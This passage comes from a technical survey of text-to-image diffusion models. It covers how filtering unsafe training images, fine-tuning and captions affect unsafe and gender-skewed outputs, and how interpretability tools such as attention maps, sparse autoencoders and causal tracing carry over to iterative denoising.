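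The models were much worse at drawing things outside the range of their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. If the same holds for photographs, a model can rearrange parts it was trained on but can't produce a part that was missing from its training data. Filtering should then work best for harms that consist of a specific visible thing, such as nudity, and worst for harms that depend on how ordinary things are arranged.

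The results by category partly agree with this. The table gives the share of all generated images that LlavaGuard assigned to each category of harm:

| Category | Share of the unsafe training images | Outputs at 0% contamination | Outputs at 1.2% | Outputs at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
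| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | 1.35% | 1.99% |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | 1.31% | 2.29% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.53% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Compared with the 1.2 percent model, the clean model produced 40 percent fewer images classified as nudity and 25 percent fewer classified as sexual, but only 9 percent fewer classified as violent. The number classified as hate or self-harm didn't fall. Weapons and drugs made up the largest share of the unsafe training images, yet removing them had a modest effect. The safe images may still have contained many weapons in settings that the classifier labeled harmless.

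Self-harm is difficult to judge from these figures. The original data contained only about 200 self-harm images. The researchers added equal numbers of copies from each category, which raised that number to about 35,000 in the 5 percent dataset, but self-harm still made up only 0.82 percent of the outputs. However, the categories used by the classifier, LlavaGuard, don't match those of the prompts. In a sample of 4,000 images from the clean model, 68 (1.7 percent) were unsafe images from prompts about self-harm. LlavaGuard must have assigned most of them to other categories, such as violence.

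The explanation is weakest for nudity. The clean model still produced nudity in 2.7 percent of its images, although its training data contained no images that LlavaGuard recognised as nude. The model might assemble a nude body from swimwear photographs and statues, but borderline training images and false alarms would explain the result at least as well. The effect of model size doesn't support the explanation either. A version with three times as many weights had almost the same floor, at 16.3 percent, though a larger model might be expected to compose better.

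A more direct test would remove one ingredient completely, such as every knife, and check whether the scenes that need it disappear. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) mention an earlier model that couldn't draw people after its developers removed images of them from the training data. They also argue that removing only illegal images isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it has seen separately. In their own experiments with a harmless stand-in, imperfect filtering of one ingredient gave only limited protection. This evidence supports composition as one cause of the floor, but nobody yet knows how much of the floor it explains.

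### Training the model further

Developers usually fine-tune a finished model on a small set of attractive images. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models with about 3,100 images that all four classifiers considered safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose for every model, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent for the clean model and from 20.6 to 26.6 percent for the 1.2 percent model. Before fine-tuning, filtering the original data meant that the clean model produced a fifth fewer unsafe outputs than the 1.2 percent model, but afterwards it produced only 5 percent fewer. Its advantage over the 9.6 percent model shrank proportionally less, from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

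The researchers think fine-tuning makes the model more capable and its images more realistic, so it carries out unsafe requests more convincingly. Visual defects could also explain the rise, because the training went through the small dataset more than 1,600 times. But a much shorter run produced the same 8.7-point rise, which makes defects from overlong training a less likely cause. With SafeCLIP the rise was 9.4 points, but that model was still safer than the one with the standard encoder, at 18.6 percent against 24.5 percent.

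Fine-tuning on the missing content can undo filtering even more directly. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9.1 million photographs after filtering out nearly all paintings and drawings. They then taught it the styles of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings by each. In a survey, 76 percent of participants preferred its imitations to those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name. Anyone who can download a filtered model could presumably restore other missing content in the same way.

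Greater capability might also explain why newer models do worse on safety tests. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe rate rose by about 6 points per release year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat. The researchers note that this pattern would fit developers filtering out nudity and leaving in other categories. But in their own experiments, natural levels of contamination had no clear effect on hate or self-harm, so unfiltered training data are less likely to be the main reason for the trend.

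### Filtering, captions and gender balance

Filtering unsafe images out of a dataset can also change who appears in the images that remain. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described two models trained with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one after violent and sexual images were removed. The filtered model produced less explicit content. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model favoured men, but the filtered model drew almost only men.

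The filter made "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions and "man" 6 percent less frequent. This difference seems too small to explain the result. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen only from 50 to about 48 percent of their combined uses. The losses may have been larger in certain contexts, and OpenAI published no counts of the generated images.

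To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, as if the dataset contained it four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words returned to within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model's outputs came much closer to those of the unfiltered model. OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce the quality of their models' images, but they did not measure the images' gender balance.

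Balancing the training images doesn't guarantee balanced outputs either. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) reports that a diffusion model trained on equal numbers of men's and women's faces from the FairFace dataset generated more men than women. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) found a skew towards women after training on balanced subsets of FairFace, and the skew grew with the size of the subset. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found much smaller differences with larger datasets. The opposite directions of the skews suggest that they depend on details of the training or the classifier, not on a general tendency of diffusion models to generate one gender more often.

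Captions also matter in text-to-image models. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on one million images, varying only the captions. One version used the original web captions from LAION, and others used captions written by a vision-language model. The researchers then generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations.

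Men made up 68 percent of the people in the training images for these occupations. They made up about the same share of the people mentioned in the machine-written captions, but only 41 percent of those mentioned in the web captions. Before the additional training, 52 percent of the people in the generated images were men. This share rose to 70 percent after training on the machine-written captions and to 62 percent after training on the web captions.

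The difference of 8 points must come from the captions, since the images and their order were the same. But training on the web captions still made the model generate more men than before, even though those captions mentioned women more often than men. The model seems to have moved towards the balance of men and women in the images, and moved further when the captions described the images accurately.

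This result does not quite fit Seshadri and colleagues' account of captions. If web captions state a woman's gender more often than a man's, a model trained further on them should produce more men for prompts that leave gender out than one trained on accurate captions, but here it produced fewer. However, the additional training was short and the web captions were often unrelated to the image, so the model may have learned less from them.

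Individual occupations could differ sharply from the average. The supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* reports that men made up less than 30 percent of the psychologists in both the training images and the captions, but about 80 percent of those the models generated. The researchers found few psychologists in the training data, so the models may have relied on what they had learned earlier or from other occupations.

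## How far tools built for transformers work on iterative denoising

Retraining treats the network as a closed box, so it doesn't matter how the network produces a picture. Tools that look inside the network depend much more on that process. Researchers developed causal tracing, and did much of their work on sparse autoencoders, using language models. They developed TRAK on classifiers. In both kinds of model, a single run of the network produces the answer under study, whereas a diffusion model may run the same weights fifty times to produce one picture.

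### One run and fifty runs

Like a diffusion model, a language model runs repeatedly, once for each new token, and takes its earlier output as input. But each token stays fixed once produced, so researchers can study the run that produced it. A diffusion model revises the whole picture at every step, so no single run accounts for a feature such as a nurse's face. With a simple sampler, only the half-finished picture passes from one step to the next, and the network recomputes all its activations.

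In the first denoising steps, the image is almost all noise, so a feature for smiles can't be responding to a visible smile. Activations change in size and pattern as the noise clears, which makes them hard to compare between steps. Gradients from the noisiest steps can also dominate the total influence score unless researchers rescale them, as Liu and colleagues do.

Activations in an image model also correspond to locations in the picture. Causal tracing copies activations from one run to the same position in another. Positions are easy to match when two sentences differ in one word, but two pictures may have the face in different places. Researchers therefore use the same seed and change the prompt as little as possible, though changing only the gender word can still rearrange the scene.

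Guidance adds another complication because it combines two predictions, one from running the model with the prompt and one from running it without. At a guidance scale of 7.5 (w = 6.5), adding 0.1 to only the prediction with the prompt raises the guided prediction by 0.75, while adding 0.1 to both raises it by 0.1. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on which runs it alters. Chen and colleagues altered both in Stable Diffusion 3, but FLUX.1-dev by default doesn't need the run without the prompt.

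All of this applies whether the network is a U-Net or a transformer. SDXL Turbo is a U-Net that can make a picture in one step, while FLUX.1-dev is a transformer that takes many. The transformer's layers resemble those of a language model, which makes some tools easier to attach, but each denoising step still builds on the one before.

### How later steps undo or amplify a change

Suppose a single number d measures how far a picture has moved from what the model would have drawn without an intervention. At each step, the network multiplies the existing difference by m, and the researcher may add a push u:

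dₖ₊₁ = m · dₖ + uₖ

If m is below 1, later steps shrink the difference, and if it is above 1, they enlarge it. The table shows the final difference after six steps:

| Intervention | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push of 1 at the first step only | 0.03 | 1 | 2.49 |
| A push of 1 at all six steps | 1.97 | 6 | 9.93 |

Later denoising steps can shrink or amplify a change made at an earlier one. If a researcher suppresses a feature for women's faces once, near the start, later steps can restore the face because the prompt still contains "nurse" at every step. A change can grow if, for example, a slightly different outline makes a man's face the better guess at the next step, and that guess makes the outline clearer.

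A test that suppresses a feature at one denoising step can miss a feature that matters over the whole run. A test can also overstate the effect of a small push when later steps produce most of the resulting change.

Lei and Yao (2026) derive the general version of this recursion in *SharedSAE*. In a real model, m is a matrix that varies by step and picture, so a change in layout may grow while a change in colour fades. The final difference is approximately the sum of the pushes, each multiplied by the matrices of the steps that follow it. The same feature direction can therefore have different effects at different steps.

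The formula is reliable only for small changes, and erasure often uses large ones. For general concepts, Lei and Yao set the strength of their subtraction to 10, though they capped the relative size of the change at each step. When they suppressed the features for a horse, the model sometimes drew something else, such as a person, in the horse's outline. After they removed a green truck, the background turned green where the truck had been. Lei and Yao suggest that the coarse layout forms early and persists, so later steps fill the same space with something related.

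### When layout and style settle

Averaging over steps can hide when a harm arose. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 for the first five of fifty steps and zero afterwards, and another has an activation of 1 throughout. Both average 1, so ranking by average activation would place them equally. But their effects could be very different if the gender of the person in the image settles during the first five steps. DAAM maps also lose this timing because they add up attention from all steps.

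The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To label the features, they generated images from 40,000 prompts, outlined the objects automatically, and checked which objects each feature's activation map overlapped. They then used the labelled features to predict where the objects named in 5,000 new prompts would appear.

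At the first step, the model's estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable, but the predicted masks already had an average intersection over union of about 0.26 with the finished objects. These masks were at best a rough guide, since a mask of the whole picture scored about 0.21 in Tang and colleagues' test, though on different images. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off, partly because the automatic outlines used as the standard were imperfect.

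Tinaz and colleagues also tried to change the pictures at different points in the denoising process. To move an object, they amplified its features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere. They tested ten objects in all four quarters. To change the style, they amplified a feature for cartoons, paintings or beach scenes across the whole image, using 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as a success if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the target words by any amount.

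| When they intervened | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Perceptual change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of the process | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Edits meant to move objects worked well only at the start of denoising, given that chance alone would put the object in the right quarter of the image 25 percent of the time. In one picture, an edit midway through denoising that should have moved a large book turned a teacup into a second book instead. Style edits worked best in the middle. Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the style, and late ones changed little except texture.

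The comparison of stages isn't entirely fair, because the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 early on, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and the last stage contained half as many steps. Some of the early stage's advantage may come from its higher strength setting. The style measure is also lenient, since an arbitrary change might raise the similarity about half the time. The size of the gain is better evidence that the middle stage is the best time to change a style, as the gain there was about three times as large as at either end.

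Tinaz and colleagues think the early edits had to be so strong because information bypassed the edited layer through the U-Net's skip connections and through the run without the prompt. The second explanation is less convincing, because guidance magnifies a change made only in the run with the prompt. Tinaz and colleagues expect transformers to avoid the problem with skip connections. But in a transformer that processes text and image tokens together, editing the image tokens leaves the text tokens at that layer unchanged, so information from the prompt can still bypass the edit.

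These results concern position and painting style, so they don't show when a stereotype, such as the apparent gender of a face, becomes fixed. Chen and colleagues intervened against stereotypes only while noise makes up at least 70 percent of the mixture, because previous work suggested that such traits form early. Their ablation varied the layers, the strength and how the direction was chosen, but not this period. Repeating the intervention in the middle and at the end of denoising would show whether the early steps matter most.

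### What attention maps show early on

Keeping the attention maps for each step separate avoids the loss from averaging. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* takes this approach for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 60 prompts, 16 seeds per prompt and 30 steps. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* measures how spread out a token's map is by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the token's attention at place i. A map spread evenly over 4,096 places has an entropy of 8.3, and one spread evenly over 64 places has 4.2. Entropy alone can't detect movement, because a compact patch has the same entropy on the left of the picture as on the right. So the method also measures the difference between the maps at consecutive steps.

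In a picture of a bird on a branch, the maps for "bird" changed most in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. If the map for "nurse" covered the face for ten steps and the uniform for the other twenty, this method would show the shift, whereas a map summed over all the steps would mostly show the uniform. The researchers divide the process into four phases to help readers, but don't claim that other models have the same phases or that the maps identify causes.

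*Diffusion Probe* tests how much the early maps reveal about the finished picture. Its developers trained a small network on attention maps for 15,000 prompts to predict the picture's score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences. They tested it on 5,000 other prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores when the maps come from different steps out of 25:

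| Step | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

SDXL is a U-Net and the other two are transformers, but the pattern is the same in all three. This suggests that the timing comes from gradual denoising rather than from the network's design.

A good prediction at step 5 doesn't mean that the picture is settled by then, because some prompts are harder than others with any seed, and the probe may partly recognise the hard ones. Choosing among seeds for the same prompt removes this advantage. Using the probe to pick one of ten seeds raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 for SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX.1-dev. Without the score of the best seed in each group, it is hard to say how good these choices were.

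The probe predicts quality, and nobody has shown that it can also predict harm. Friedrich and colleagues' prompts would make a good test, because for 40 percent of them the seed determined whether the image was unsafe. If a probe could pick out the unsafe seeds at step 5, that would show that the maps already differed by then.

### When text and image share an attention layer

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 compute queries, keys and values for both the text tokens and the places in the image, and put them all into one attention operation:

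outputs = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d) · V

The attention formula is the usual one, but the rows of Q, K and V now cover both text and image tokens, so the text vectors also change from layer to layer.

This effect comes from the architecture, and iteration adds to it. The text vectors start again from the text encoder's output at each denoising step, so the drift towards a stereotype that Chen and colleagues found in the text vectors of neutral prompts can't pass directly from one step to the next. It can build up only through its effect on the picture.

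In the joint design, an investigator can still extract the attention weights between a word and each place in the image, but the word's vector may already contain information from the image. Mapping a word that isn't in the prompt is also harder. With a U-Net, the investigator can compare the saved queries with the key for "woman" after the image is generated. In the joint design, "woman" would need a vector that has passed through the same layers as the prompt's words, but adding it to the prompt would change the image.

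Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solve this by adding concept tokens that can draw on the image and on each other, while the image and prompt tokens ignore them. The concept tokens pass through the network with the weights meant for text, and the picture stays exactly the same. The method then compares the attention layer's output vector at each place with its output vectors for the concepts:

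share of concept c = exp(o_place · o_c) / Σ exp(o_place · o_k)

The sum runs over all the concepts on the investigator's list. If the products are 3 for "woman", 2 for "uniform" and 0 for "wall", the shares are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Without "uniform" on the list, the share for "woman" rises to 0.95, even though the picture is the same. A list with "woman" but not "man" could therefore highlight a man's face.

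Helbling and colleagues tested the method with FLUX.1 [schnell] on 4,276 photographs that each show one main object. It scored an average intersection over union of 71.0 percent, compared with 59.9 for FLUX's ordinary attention weights and 64.6 for DAAM on SDXL. On photographs with several kinds of object, it scored 51.4 percent, compared with 27.0 for the ordinary weights. The output vectors include what the tokens' values contribute, which the ordinary weights leave out, and this may be why the method locates objects better.

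The test used real photographs with noise added, and the method worked best at moderate noise levels, so the results are weaker evidence about the first steps of generating a new picture. Helbling and colleagues also took their maps from the last ten of 18 early layers, in which text and image have separate weights. Layers 26 and 54, two of the four that Chen and colleagues singled out for stereotypes in FLUX.1-dev, come later in the network. As with open-vocabulary maps in a U-Net, a bright map for "woman" doesn't show what led the model to draw a woman.

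### Sparse autoencoders for several steps

An autoencoder trained at one step may describe another step poorly. Separate autoencoders for each step avoid this, but the features in one dictionary then have no fixed counterparts in another. Tinaz and colleagues had to match features across steps by the similarity of their labels. Cywiński and Deja used one dictionary for all steps without giving it the step number as input. *TIDE*, which is for diffusion transformers, also uses one dictionary but rescales and shifts the activations according to the step before encoding them. It reports features for 3D structure, meaning and object class, and applies them to image editing and style transfer.

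Even a shared dictionary describes each step separately. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the whole sequence of activations at each place in the image. Much of an activation continues from the previous step, so the method first fits a linear prediction from that step and keeps only what the prediction misses. Suppose an activation goes from 10 to 9 to 12, and the prediction is 0.9 times the previous value. The predictions for the second and third steps are 9 and 8.1, so the autoencoder receives 10, 0 and 3.9, where the 3.9 shows that something new appeared at the third step.

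Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features show when a change happens by switching the prompt partway through generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example from a cat to a tiger. They used 290 pairs of prompts and four possible switch times. Using the five features that changed most, their method identified the right time in 60 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An autoencoder trained on the full activations also got 25 percent, because it assigned nearly every switch to the earliest time.

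In a control that used the second prompt from the beginning, the method placed the change in the earliest interval for 260 of 290 pictures. When a classifier could use all their features, separate autoencoders for each step found the switch more accurately, with 63 percent correct against 45 percent. But they can't follow one feature through the denoising process.

The approach also worked on a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels. With five features and three possible times, it was right in 62 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a dictionary like TIDE's. Part of this advantage came from the size of the change, since the two methods did equally well once the researchers removed that information.

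This method comes closest to showing when a trait entered a picture, but its timing is coarse because it samples only every tenth step. A prompt switch is also an abrupt change from outside, whereas a stereotype develops while the prompt stays the same. Yeung and colleagues say their method does not establish what a feature means or what causal role it plays.

Lei and Yao extended a single dictionary across four U-Net blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. A small adapter for each block makes the activations comparable, and an adjustment for the step and block changes how readily each feature fires. The shared dictionary let them see that activity related to a concept generally shifts from an early block towards middle and later ones. In the early block, the average overlap between the top five features and those at the start fell from 0.746 to 0.485, so a list of important features made at the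 first step is badly out of date by the end.

Even so, Lei and Yao choose the ten features to suppress by averaging each feature's score over steps, which can hide a feature that matters only briefly. Adjusting for the step also made little difference to how consistently they found the same features in different time windows, with an overlap of 0.735 with the adjustment and 0.720 without it.

Their suppression of nudity looks very effective. They took 139 I2P prompts for which NudeNet flagged the unmodified model's image. After suppression, it flagged only one image, because of a bare foot. As in earlier tests with NudeNet, the count includes bellies and armpits and doesn't measure how many images the suppression damaged.

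One-step models avoid most of these difficulties because they have no later steps to undo or amplify a change. Their features are also easier to find consistently. Lei and Yao listed the top ten features for eight kinds of object using different seeds. The lists shared between eight and nine features for autoencoders on SDXL Turbo (an overlap of 0.737) and about seven for Lei and Yao's own autoencoders on the fifty-step model (0.525). They think the differences between seeds accumulate over the longer process.

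### What carries over

| Tool | What carries over | What had to change | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | The weights between words and places help locate objects | Separate maps for each step; concept tokens for models with joint attention | Whether early maps predict an unsafe or stereotyped picture |
| Sparse autoencoders | The encoder, the decoder and the limit on active features | Dictionaries for each step, adjustments for the step, or training on whole sequences | Whether the features show when a stereotype enters under an unchanged prompt |
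| Causal tracing | Copying one layer's activations from one run to another | Matching seeds and layouts; a choice of steps; separate treatment of text and image tokens | Whether the layers that matter for a stereotype change during denoising |
| Steering and suppression | Adding or subtracting a direction | Repetition over many steps; limits on size; a choice of guidance run | Which steps are necessary for a given harm |
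| Influence functions | Gradients corrected for curvature | Averages over noise levels, with the same noise for each image and rescaled gradients | Accuracy for harmful outputs of full-size text-to-image models |
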